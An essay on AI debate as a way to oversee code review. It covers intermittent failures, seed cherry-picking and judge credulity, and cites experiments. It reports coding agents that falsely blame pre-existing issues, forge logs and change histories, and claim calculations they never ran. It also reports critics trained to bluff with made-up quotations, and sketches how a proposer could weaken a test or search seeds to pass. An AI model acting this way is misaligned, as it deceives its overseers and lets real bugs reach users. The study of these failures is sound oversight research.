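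The analysis presents this as a sudden decline because the script had caught nothing before March 8. That comparison is weak because the programmer added each phrase after an incident, so the script was built around the behaviour of the later period. The model also received about 80 times as many requests in March as in February. The user's typed corrections show a smaller increase, with 6 complaints about disowned problems before March 8 and 13 after.

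A more basic problem is that the script counted phrases without checking whether they were true. An agent that says a failure existed before its change may be right. Checking this would require running the same tests on the earlier version of the code for each of the 73 cases, and the analysis reports no such check. The count shows that agents give this excuse often enough to annoy an expert user, but not how often it is false.

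Careless work is a plausible explanation. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and restored it on April 7, a period that includes every day on which the script counted excuses. A separate bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning began only on March 26. In the same sessions, the agent went from reading 6.6 files per edit to reading 2.0, and by mid-March a third of its edits were to files it hadn't recently read. An agent that has barely looked at the code can't know whether a failure is old, so it could easily guess "existing issue."

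### Mistakes and lies

A careless proposer and a dishonest one can write the same sentence, so the judge can't tell them apart by the wording. The judge can learn more from what the proposer had seen when it wrote the sentence. Suppose the proposer claims that the double-charge test was already failing before the change. If its own logs show 60,000 runs of the old version without a failure, it is probably lying. If the logs show that it never ran the old version, it had no basis for the claim but may have believed it. If it ran the old version and mistook a timeout for the same failure, it made an honest mistake.

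The judge can decide whether the code is correct without knowing which of these happened, because the customer is charged twice either way. Intent matters more to whoever trains the proposer, since a model that lies about tests may lie about other things. But training can also make carelessness worse. If the proposer is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its code, excuses that persuade the judge will become more common, even if the model first produced them as guesses.

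### Take the cause away

If the proposer's excuse names the right cause, removing that cause should stop the failure. For example, once the Apache Commons developers stopped comparing timestamps, the clock moving to the next second could no longer make their test fail.

Calling a test flaky predicts nothing, because it doesn't identify a cause that the judge could remove to see whether the failure stops. The judge can reasonably ask the proposer for that cause, and treat the failure as unexplained until the proposer gives one.

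The test can go wrong if the judge removes only the cause that the proposer named. Suppose the job queue's double charge occurs in 1 of every 200 runs on a busy machine and 1 in 20,000 on an idle one. The proposer blames the overload. If the judge then runs the test 1,000 times on an idle machine, there is a 95% chance that every run passes. The excuse seems to hold, but the bug is still there, because load only made a thread switch in the wrong place more likely.

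To separate the two explanations, the judge should also leave the load as it is and remove the fault that the critic alleges:

| | Busy machine | Idle machine |
|---|---|---|
| Check and claim in two steps | fails 1 in 200 | fails 1 in 20,000 |
| Check and claim in one step | never fails | never fails |

If the critic changes the worker to check and claim in one indivisible step, and 1,000 runs on the busy machine then all pass, the program almost certainly caused the earlier failures. At the old failure rate, the chance of so many clean runs would be below 1%, and if the machine alone had caused the failures, they would have continued. The critic should change as little as possible, because a repair can also alter the timing and hide a different race. A billing system has to charge customers correctly on a busy machine, so "overloaded" would be a poor defence even if the failure never happened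 on an idle one.

To check the claims "it failed before this change" and "it is unrelated", the judge runs the same test on the old version, under the same conditions, and compares how often each version fails. A single failure of the old version isn't enough to rule out the change as a cause, because the change may have made a rare failure ten times more common. Suppose the old version fails in 1 of 20,000 runs and the new one in 1 of 2,000. With 6,000 runs of each, the judge should expect about three failures of the new version and probably none of the old, which is suggestive but could be luck. With 60,000 runs of each, the judge should expect about 30 failures of the new version and 3 of the old, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. If both versions fail equally often, the change didn't cause the failures, but the code may still be wrong.

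Anthropic's investigation shows that removing possible causes can work where watching for failures doesn't. At first the company found user complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own use and tests did not reproduce the problems. The forgetting bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. It seemed erratic because it affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find the cause, which then let them fix the bug. They tracked down another problem by deleting lines from the model's instructions one at a time. A line that limited the length of answers had lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%, so they removed it.

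A dishonest proposer may also make the failure stop by weakening the test. For example, it could "repair" the job-queue test so that it checks for at least one charge instead of exactly one. The test would then pass even when a customer is charged twice. The judge can catch this by running the repaired test on a version of the program altered to charge every customer twice. If the test still passes, the repair only stopped the test from detecting the bug.

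## When does one failing seed prove a bug, and when is it cherry-picked?

One failing seed proves a bug if the code must never fail in that way. If the code may fail in some share of runs, one failing seed proves almost nothing, because a critic who tries enough seeds will find one even in good code. The judge therefore has to determine the requirement before looking at any seeds.

The job queue could have both kinds of requirement. The program must never charge a customer twice for one job. This is a universal requirement, meaning that every permitted run must satisfy it. Job times vary between runs because when two workers try to take the same job, each waits a random time before trying again. The company might require at least 95% of runs to finish the job within one second. This is a rate requirement, and code that misses the limit in 2% of runs meets it.

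If nobody wrote down whether a requirement applies to every run, the debaters will argue about it. A critic with a failing seed will say that "a job should finish within one second" covers every job, while the proposer will say it describes the typical job. The judge can check the specification or consider how much harm one failure does. Allowing some jobs to be slow doesn't excuse other failures, so if the critic's seed produces a run that is slow and charges the customer twice, the second charge is still a bug.

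### Seeds as counterexamples

Two testing methods rely on single failing seeds. In property-based testing, a developer states a property that should hold for every valid input, such as "sorting a list never loses an item". A tool uses a seed to generate many random inputs and checks the property on each. If one input breaks it, the tool reports that input, and the developer has a bug to fix, no matter how many inputs passed first.

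Deterministic simulation testing does the same for whole systems. The developers run all the parts of a system inside a simulator, which uses one seed to decide the order of events, the delays and the faults. *Correct and robust, choose both*, a blog post about the database FoundationDB, gives the example of a test that failed under seed 1094093328. A single command with that seed, the name of the test file and the setting for injected faults repeats the failure on a developer's own machine. (For this to work, the simulator has to control more than the random numbers, and S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* lists thread scheduling, the clock and all outside communication as well.)

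Suppose the critic runs the original job queue in such a simulator with 100,000 seeds, finds 50 that lead to a double charge, and gives the judge one of those 50. The judge replays it and sees both workers find the job free and charge the customer. That takes one run instead of the thousands the judge would need without the seed. The seed proves the bug even though the other 99,950 cause no double charge, because the requirement allows none at all. The judge needs to know how many seeds the critic tried only to estimate how rare the failure is in the simulator.

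A failing seed proves a bug only if the test checks the right thing. *CoverUp* (2024), which describes a tool that uses a language model to write tests, gives an example of a faulty test. The program under test picks a random blood type. The model's test listed the valid types but spelled two of them with a zero instead of the letter O, so it fails whenever the program picks one of those two. A critic could replay that failure for the judge every time, even though the program is correct.

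Some tests also have random verdicts. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) collected 17 properties for testing probabilistic programs, whose correct output is a distribution rather than a single value. These tests usually draw samples and compare them statistically, which sometimes fails by bad luck. The paper calls a test "theoretically flaky" if each run has some chance of passing and some chance of failing, and 14 of the 17 properties can lead to such tests. A failing seed for one of these tests can reproduce the failure every time even if the code is correct, because replaying the seed can redraw the same unlucky sample.

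### States that the real system cannot reach

Disputes are hardest when a failing seed puts the simulator in a state that may be impossible in reality. Suppose the proposer has fixed the job queue so that workers claim a job in one indivisible database operation. Under the critic's seed, worker A claims the job and charges the customer. The simulated database then crashes and loses the claim it had already confirmed. Worker B finds the job unclaimed and charges the customer again.

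The run replays every time, but it shows a bug only if the real database can lose a confirmed write. The proposer can cite the database's documented guarantee that confirmed writes survive a crash. The critic might answer that the guarantee depends on a setting the company has switched off for speed, and show the configuration file. Or it might find a report of a real crash in which the same database lost data. The judge can check any of this evidence without understanding the whole run.

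The judge can get the debate to such a point by asking the proposer to name the first step in the run that could not happen in production. A proposer who only says that the simulation is "unrealistic" has not answered. The critic can switch off the injected faults one at a time and keep only those needed to reproduce the failure. If the customer still pays twice with every fault switched off, the proposer's objection to the faults fails. If one fault remains, the debaters only have to argue about that one.

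A dishonest critic can add impossible faults to the simulator until the program fails. FoundationDB has a feature called Buggify that lets the database's own code help the simulator inject faults. This finds bugs faster, but each injected fault has to be something the real system might do. The debaters should agree on a list of permitted faults before the critic starts searching. The judge can also run the simulator on a program that both sides accept as correct. If that program fails too, the problem is probably in the simulator.

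*Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler dispute of this kind. The researchers' tool, FLASH, reruns tests with different seeds. In AllenNLP, a language-processing library, it found a seed under which a test generated a random list of labels with no positive ones. The function under test measures how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones, so it failed. The researchers and the library's developers agreed that it should fail on such a list, and changed the test to include at least one positive label. The developers' defence was that they had never guaranteed a result for a list without positives. This differs from saying that such a list can't occur, since one easily can in real use.

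A simulator can also miss real bugs, which helps a dishonest proposer. Many simulators run everything on a single thread and switch tasks only when the running one has to wait for something. If the job queue's check and write both happen in memory, the worker never waits between them, so no seed will produce the double charge, even though real threads could. The proposer could run a million seeds and truthfully report that all of them passed.

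### How a search spoils the evidence

The company's speed test allows up to 5% of runs to be slow. Suppose the code is slow in 2% of runs, so it complies. A critic that tries 200 seeds will find at least one slow run with probability 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. It can then show the judge that seed without mentioning the others.

The proposer can do the reverse. Suppose the code is slow in 20% of runs, four times the limit. Five seeds will all pass with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. If the proposer tries 12 batches of five, at least one batch will be clean with probability 1 − (1 − 0.33)^12, or 99%. This takes only 60 runs, and the judge sees five passes out of five.

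In both cases, every run that the debater shows is real and repeatable. The judge's mistake would be to treat the seeds as if the debater had drawn them once:

| What the debater shows | Chance if the code fails 2% of runs | Chance if it fails 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One failing seed, drawn once | 2% | 20% |
| One failing seed, found among 200 | 98% | practically 100% |
| Five clean seeds, drawn once | 90% | 33% |
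| Five clean seeds, best of 12 batches | practically 100% | 99% |

If the critic draws only one seed, a failure is ten times as likely with the bad code as with the good code, so seeing one should make the judge fairly more confident that the code is bad. If the critic searches 200 seeds, it will almost certainly find a failure in either kind of code, so the judge learns almost nothing from seeing one. Five passing seeds are weak evidence that the code is good even when they are the only ones run, and they are no evidence when they were picked from 12 batches.

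### How much a chosen seed can gain

Training and testing a model both involve random choices, so machine-learning researchers have measured how much results depend on seeds. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard warned that computer-vision researchers commonly reported a single run. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classified 85 articles by language researchers and found that 48 used seeds in a risky way, including 24 that relied on one fixed seed.

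*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on the AIME'24 mathematics competition varied by up to 15 percentage points between seeds. The competition has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds about 3 points.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a researcher who cherry-picks seeds. Differentially private training adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. The simulation drew ten training runs from a set of 500 that differed only in their seeds, kept the best three and called them a new method. It then compared these with three random runs of the same method. In 1,000 repetitions, a standard statistical test found the "new method" significantly better 141 to 191 times, depending on the amount of noise. Without cherry-picking,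 it should have found a significant difference about 50 times. A cruder comparison of averages and spreads, which the study describes as common, wrongly favored the "new method" 345 to 402 times.

Trying more seeds inflates the best score more, but with diminishing returns. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect of reporting the best of several seeds on 1,965 datasets, using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For random forests, which grow many randomised decision trees, the best of 5 seeds inflated the score by 0.012 and the best of 100 by 0.026. For logistic regression, the gain was zero because every seed gave the same model. The gain also depends on the setting. The best of ten seeds gained 0.016 in this experiment and 0.045 in a separate one by Roth. The gain also shrank as samples grew, from 0.137 with 50 rows to 0.005 with 10,000.

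A pass-or-fail test is easier to exploit than a score by trying more seeds. Going from 5 seeds to 100 roughly doubled the gain for random forests, but it raises the critic's chance of finding a slow run in the compliant job queue from 10% to 87%.

The judge can't tell from the number alone whether a debater cherry-picked a seed. Some practitioners believe that 42 is a lucky seed, but *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds across a range of language tasks and found none that was consistently better. A debater has to search again for each program, and the seed that works may be an odd-looking number or a familiar one like 42.

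Choosing a good seed is sometimes legitimate. If a company trains a model with ten seeds and ships the best one, its customers only use that model. The company still has to test the model on new data, because the score that got it selected was partly luck. Likewise, if a program always runs with seed 42 and nothing else about it is random, runs with other seeds are not permitted runs. Choosing a good seed is not legitimate for the job queue, because its workers draw new waiting times every day, or for differentially private training, because its privacy guarantee depends on nobody choosing or predicting the noise.

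### Fixed seeds in test suites

Developers often set a fixed seed in a test to stop it from being flaky. Dutta, Shi and colleagues examined 79 fixes for flaky tests in 20 machine-learning projects. Developers set a fixed seed in 12 of them and repaired the code under test in only 9. One test in PySyft, a library for private machine learning, originally checked that a model's error fell during training. The error sometimes didn't fall, so the developers set the seed to 42, shortened the training and required the error to equal exactly 0.18085284531116486.

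Rerunning a test with a fixed seed gives no evidence about how it behaves with other seeds. If the job queue's speed test always uses seed 42, then 6,000 clean runs all use the same random waiting times, and the proposer can truthfully say that the test has never failed. The judge has to check whether the test sets a seed and, if so, remove or change the seed.

Dutta and colleagues removed the fixed seeds from two projects and reran the tests to see what the seeds might hide. In geomstats, a geometry library that can run on NumPy or TensorFlow, one test then failed on TensorFlow, which by default stores numbers less precisely than NumPy. The researchers count this as a subtle bug that the seed had hidden. But the fix that the developers accepted loosened the test's tolerance, so a proposer could reasonably say that the library had been fine.

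The developers of the second project, PsyNeuLink, rejected a similar change. They wanted the test to fail whenever the sequence of random numbers changed, so they could look at each failure and decide whether their code was responsible. Fixing the seed is a sensible way to notice changes, but a judge can't learn from it how the code behaves under other seeds.

Fixing the seeds of tests is common in machine-learning projects. *To Seed or Not to Seed?* (Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic, 2022) reports 461 tests in 114 such projects that fail without their seeds. Many of these failures may come from tests that are too strict. The researchers tried remedies other than fixing the seed on 42 of the tests, such as changing the accepted range of results, and developers had accepted 19 of these changes by publication.

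Other researchers recommend setting seeds. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022) lists an unset seed as a fault because it makes results impossible to reproduce and slows debugging. A test can avoid both problems by drawing a new seed for each run and logging it. Developers can then replay any failure from its logged seed, while reruns still try different seeds.

Even with fresh seeds, a proposer can hide a bug behind a loose limit. *FASER*, by Xia, Dutta and colleagues, studied 87 random tests that compare a result with a fixed limit, and found that 23 had limits looser than necessary. One test in CleverHans, a library for attacking machine-learning models, required an error measure to stay below 0.5. When the researchers inserted a bug by changing a minus sign to a plus, the results got worse but stayed under 0.5. They calculated that correct code would pass more than 99%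 of the time with a limit of 0.29, which would catch more bugs. In FASER, the developer chooses the lowest acceptable chance of passing, which amounts to a rate requirement. The tool then looks for the best limit that meets it.

### Fix the code first, then draw the seeds

If the proposer knows the seeds in advance, it can change the code until it passes on them, without improving it. Adding one pointless call to the random generator at the start of the program shifts all the later random numbers, which has much the same effect as choosing a new seed. If the code fails 20% of the time, each such edit gives it another 33% chance of passing on five known seeds. A critic can use the same method by editing the test until the code fails.

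Both debaters should hand over the final code and the final test before anyone draws the seeds for a rate requirement. It is simplest for the judge to draw them. If the debaters don't trust the judge's choice, each can submit a sealed number and the judge can combine the two (debate theorists use a similar method to let two parties flip a coin). The numbers have to be sealed because a debater who saw the other's number could try different replies until the combined seed favored its side.

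The debaters can also take the seeds from a public event that hasn't happened yet, such as the next lottery draw. In either case, a debater must not be able to back out after seeing the seeds. A proposer that can withdraw its code, make a trivial edit and ask for new seeds can again try batch after batch, and after 12 attempts it will have a clean one.

These restrictions should not apply to a critic looking for a counterexample to a universal requirement. It may choose any seeds and try as many as it likes. If it were limited to five jointly drawn seeds, it would miss nearly every rare double charge.

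Another common remedy is to make debaters disclose how many seeds they tried. If the critic says "one failure in 200 seeds", the judge can infer that the failure rate is probably well under 5%. But the judge can't easily verify the number. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which deals with selective explanations of automated decisions, recommends declaring the seeds in advance. It also points out that an auditor who reproduces the declared runs learns nothing about runs the other party left out.

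Fresh seeds avoid this problem, because earlier searching has no effect on them. Suppose the judge draws 200 new seeds for the speed test. The code that fails 2% of runs should fail about 4 times, and the code that fails 20% should fail about 40 times. A program exactly at the 5% limit has only a 3% chance of failing 4 times or fewer, so 4 failures are good evidence that the code complies. Eight failures would be inconclusive, and the judge would need more seeds.

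The judge can sometimes manage with fewer runs by recording how long each job took as well as whether it passed. Xia and colleagues estimate pass rates in this way. They start from Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at most 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its average. If jobs take 0.5 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the one-second limit is five standard deviations away, and at most 1/25 of runs, or 4%, can exceed it. (With only a few runs, the average and the spread are themselves uncertain, and Xia and colleagues use a version of the inequality that allows for this.)

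Comparing two versions of a program takes more runs when the difference between them is small. A common rule of thumb is that each version needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² seeds, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, measured a σ of about 5 percentage points. It calculated that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per version, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Three seeds are therefore weak evidence for a proposer's claim that a change made the queue slightly faster, even if the proposer chose them honestly.

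The seeds must also reach every random part of the program. Dutta, Shi and colleagues found projects that used several random number generators and had seeded them inconsistently. A judge who doesn't know which generator causes the slow runs should vary them all, although leaving one fixed may do little harm. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), holding one of two training seeds constant kept the variance within 20% of its full value on three language tasks.

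### How a debater can steer a "verifiable" seed

A debater may take its seeds from a public recipe, such as "the first digits of pi", so that everyone can check that it didn't pick them by hand. Cryptographers have shown that such a recipe doesn't rule out cherry-picking.

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on elliptic curves, which standards bodies choose. A dishonest body might choose a curve with a weakness that only it knows about. To reassure users, several standards include a seed with each curve and derive the curve from it with a hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse. The body can't start from a weak curve and work back to a seed, but it can try different seeds until one produces a weak curve.

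Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) did this in *How to manipulate curve standards*, using a harmless stand-in for the weakness. They searched for curves in which one number began with the characters BADA55EC, which happens by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries. Finding one such curve took 7 hours on 41 graphics cards. Anyone who checks the curve will find that the hash is correct, but the researchers explain that this check verifies only the hash computation and would give the same result if the seed had not been chosen at random.

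The usual safeguard against a cherry-picked seed is to derive it from a famous constant, such as pi or e, whose digits nobody can choose. Bernstein and colleagues got around this by varying the procedure. They could pick the constant, the hash function, the length of the seed, the place in the constant where it starts, whether to round, and how to move on to the next seed if the first fails. Each choice had only a few options, all easy to defend, but together they gave millions of procedures. They tried about a million, looking for a pattern that turns up about once in 131,000, and found several that produced it. One of these starts from the cosine of 1, and its description sounds more careful than that of the real standard it imitates.

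A proposer could do the same in a code-review debate. Seeds 0 to 4, seeds 1 to 5, the first five primes and the digits of today's date all look like innocent choices, and a dozen such recipes are enough to find five clean seeds for code that fails 20% of the time. Code with that failure rate passes 62 seeds in a row about once in a million attempts, so a proposer who tried a million recipes could expect to find roughly one with 62 clean seeds. The search would take about 5 million runs, since most recipes hit a failure early. At 2 seconds a run, a hundred machines could finish in little more than a day.

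A public source such as a lottery has the same weakness if the debater picks the details after the draw. The debater could choose which country's lottery to use, which week, and how to turn the numbers into seeds. So the debaters have to write down the whole procedure before the draw, including the hash function and the number of seeds. They can try as many procedures as they like before then, but they can't know which will give a clean batch.

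Someone also has to run the recipe, because a judge who accepts "seeds from the lottery draw" without computing them is still trusting the debater's word. The Brainpool curves, a European set, came with a published procedure and the data to verify it. Apparently nobody had tried it before the BADA55 Research Team, which found that the procedure does not produce any of the standard curves below 512 bits.

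## Do judges check evidence about code or take the debaters' word?

Some AI judges check what debaters claim about code, while others mostly repeat it. Falsely alleging a failure and falsely dismissing one both depend on a judge who accepts the claim without checking. Experiments show that such judges are common, especially among weaker models. But these experiments used programs that normally give the same output on every run, and they did not instruct any debater to lie about an intermittent failure.

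### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues compared proposer-critic debate with consultancy, in which one model writes and defends a solution without a critic. They used the 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The debaters were always stronger than the judge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

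They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. This penalises a judge who approves everything. Claude Opus 4.6 solves about 61% of the puzzles, so a judge who approved all its answers would be right 61% of the time but score only 0.38 out of 1. In the table, a point is 0.01 of macro-F1:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
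|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

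Debate helped three of the five pairs, mainly by reducing how often the judge approved a wrong answer. The share of cases with this error fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of correct answers hardly changed.

The gain on code shown in the table depends on the judge's prompt and the judge model. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 because the judge did better under consultancy. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain was only 3.3 points with the original prompt and a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler one.

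Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held for the two pairs that gained nothing. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, we can't tell from this experiment which one matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

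### Checking or repeating

For the last two columns of the table, Claude Opus reviewed the judges' correct verdicts and labeled whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. For code, it reviewed 51 to 89 verdicts for each judge and format. No person checked Opus's labels, but the gpt-oss judge's drop from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one is too large to be sampling error.

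This fall is worrying because debate is supposed to give the judge something to check. The gpt-oss judge apparently treated the critic's statement as another account to summarise rather than check.

In one of its debates, the program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input, though it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 for this input because of a special rule for 0, which the program does not have. It then approved the program with 99% confidence. Running the program once on this input would have revealed the bug, but the judges in this experiment could not run code.

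A judge with a high checking rate can still be easy to mislead. The Qwen3.5-35B judge did its own checking in nearly all the reviewed verdicts. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 rewrite of the study, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported that this judge's recall on code (roughly, the share of programs it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. They suspect that judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view. Part of the drop, though, occurs because critics tend to be wrong about harder programs, which the judge would also find harder. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what the judge did when the critic misled it.

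These critics had no reason to mislead anyone, because they could agree with the proposer and their instructions said they would lose if they rejected a solution that the judge found correct. One reader commented on the rewrite that this was a grader with extra scaffolding, not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. A judge who follows the critic does well as long as the critic is honest and competent, but would also let a dishonest critic win with a false allegation.

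Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran a more adversarial experiment in 2026. The critic had to argue that the program was wrong, and the judge could answer only "yes" or "no". One program used a formula for the average length of a random walk. The critic tried it on a small case, in which a walker starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves to a random neighbour until it has visited both ends. The formula gave 6 steps, but the critic said the right answer was 4. The judge's probability that the program was correct fell to zero.

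The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, the second returns to the middle, and from there the walker needs 3 more steps on average to reach the other end. Both the program and the critic's number were wrong. Another critique of the same program miscalculated the answer as 6, concluded that the formula worked in this case, and left the judge at 59%. Both times, the judge apparently accepted the critic's arithmetic without checking it.

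### An experiment in which debate made judges worse

Elasky and Nakasako had published much worse results for debate in February 2026. They used smaller models, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in 4 and won in 1. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw the solutions without the arguments.

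The worst result came from a format in which two GPT-5-mini proposers each wrote a program and defended it. The judge approved 30% of wrong programs when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. It could rule that both programs were wrong but rarely did. When both were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy.

Unlike in a code review, nobody in this format has the job of finding faults. Both proposers can win, so each can concentrate on defending its own program. The researchers later dropped the format for this reason. The May experiment had one proposer and a critic whose only task was to assess the proposer's solution. It also used stronger models and different problems, and it measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Accuracy favours judges who lean towards approval when most programs are correct.

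The second proposer can't be the whole explanation. The February experiment also tested a single proposer with a critic, and debate seems to have lost five of the eight comparisons with that setup.

Faulty tests may have contributed. The February programs came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the tasks and ambiguous specifications in 208. They repaired what they found, but a later review flagged problems in 646 tasks. In one, the specification asked for a series covering every day from a start date to an end date, inclusive. January 1 to January 10 should give 10 values, but the test required 9. Two debaters wrote programs that gave 10, and the judge sensibly approved both, but the test failed them, so the judge's approvals were counted as mistakes.

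The researchers blamed the 90% figure on credulous judges in February and on faulty tests and specifications in May. The May explanation seems incomplete, because the same faults would affect consultancy, where the figure was only 39%. They argue that debate makes the problem worse because a critic can truthfully cite a broken test. But the format that produced the 90% had no critic, and citing a failed test should make a judge less likely to approve. Repeating the experiment on the fully repaired tasks would help settle this.

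BigCodeBench's maintainers also list flaky tests, missing seeds and network requests that time out among its known problems. One test relies on a web address that now returns an error. The February debates may therefore have included some nondeterministic failures by accident, but nobody measured how the judges handled them.

### What counts as proof

In the May experiment, the judge's original instructions allowed it to reject a program only if it had a concrete failing input and a trace showing the wrong output. An argument that the code looked as if it could fail was not enough, and the judge was to lean towards approval when in doubt.

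This makes sense for competition problems, where the same input normally gives the same output, but in the job queue it would help a dishonest proposer. The honest critic's failing input is one job and two workers, which gives the right result in 1,999 of 2,000 runs. A judge who traces one worker and then the other will find a single charge.

The critic can meet the standard if the judge treats the schedule as part of the input. The critic then lists the steps in order: A checks, B checks, B charges, A charges. The judge can follow these steps by reading, without reproducing the failure. The proposer can still answer that a lock elsewhere rules this schedule out.

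Reading the code is less useful when the dispute is about whether a test is flaky. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) tried three language models on this task, and all struggled. A manual look at 50 cases suggested that the test code didn't contain the necessary information, which a judge can't recover by thinking harder.

Strict instructions can also lead a judge to make up evidence. In one May debate, the program was correct and both debaters said so. The judge, which was told to verify independently, rejected the program because one line supposedly corrupted a list, although the line directly above it prevents that. Elasky and colleagues found similar made-up evidence in other verdicts where the judge overruled two debaters who were right.

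### Can a critic answer an excuse?

The May experiment suggests that a critic shouldn't count on a later reply to defeat the proposer's excuse. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with debates that stopped after the critic's opening message. For the three pairs that debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict either way in 94–99% of cases, and nearly all of the benefit came from the opening message.

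Rebuttals swayed the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more easily. Adding them changed 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to approval, and only 28 the other way. It rejected fewer correct programs, but the share of cases in which it approved an incorrect one rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The proposer's defence seems to have made this judge more willing to approve programs in general, which helps a dishonest proposer.

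An honest critic should therefore use its opening to answer the likely excuses. In the job-queue debate, it could report how often the test fails, on what machine, and whether the old version also fails under the same load. If it waits for the proposer to blame the machine, its answer may come too late to matter.

This advice may not hold for intermittent failures. Once a critic has given a failing input for an ordinary bug, little is left to argue about. When the failure is intermittent, much of the argument is about whether the excuse is true, so the critic's reply could matter more.

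Two other experiments found that rebuttals sometimes help. In the Arcadia Alignment experiment, researchers generated many solutions and picked those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this selected worse programs, because some wrong ones persuaded the judge. Adding a critic fixed this, and letting the proposer reply improved the selection further. However, the main programming test had only ten problems, and rebuttals made results worse on formal proofs.

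In the other experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics problems. Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge, but they helped when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fifty words. Rebuttals may therefore be most useful when the judge is weak and the debaters have learned to win.

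### Bluffs and forged test output

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics whose reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. With the weakened judge, the critics learned to bluff. They routinely made up quotations from the proposer and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. With the normal judge, the critics mostly pointed out skipped steps and quibbled over wording. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode the instructions, and by the end these critics rarely conceded.

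A made-up quotation should be easy to catch, because the judge can see the proposer's solution. A judge who misses one would probably also believe a made-up log of a rare double charge, which is much harder to check.

Debate training still did more good than harm here. With the normal judge and a limit on critique length, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and the judge stayed reliable for longer. Without the length limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques.

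AI agents already forge evidence outside debates. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding assistants, lists 53 incidents of fabrication, a category that includes fake terminal logs. In one, an agent caused a crash and then made up a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere. A proposer could make up a similar history to support a false dismissal. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) confirmed ten responses in which a model claimed to have run a calculation it never ran.

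How often agents misreport results depends heavily on the situation. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks in which, for example, a tool reported an error and the agent had to describe what happened. They then repeated the tasks with a temptation, such as a reward, a threat or weak checking. On the tool-use tasks, the deception rate rose from 2% to 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24% to 81% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A debate offers similar temptations, since the proposer wants to win and may know that the judge can't run anything.

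A judge may be misled even without forged evidence. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put the comment "correct code" at the top of programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 85% of wrong Java programs as wrong without the comment and 66% with it. Judges remained vulnerable to such cues even when they had to write test cases before giving a score. These models are old, but *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also found that judges' verdicts on unchanged code were highly sensitive to cues in the prompt.

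### The missing experiment

Neither study by Elasky and his co-authors assigned a debater to exploit intermittent failures. The May study also removed problems that timed out from its initial set of 1,000 programming problems, and its debaters were told not to argue about running time, so an excuse such as "the machine was too slow" was unlikely to come up.

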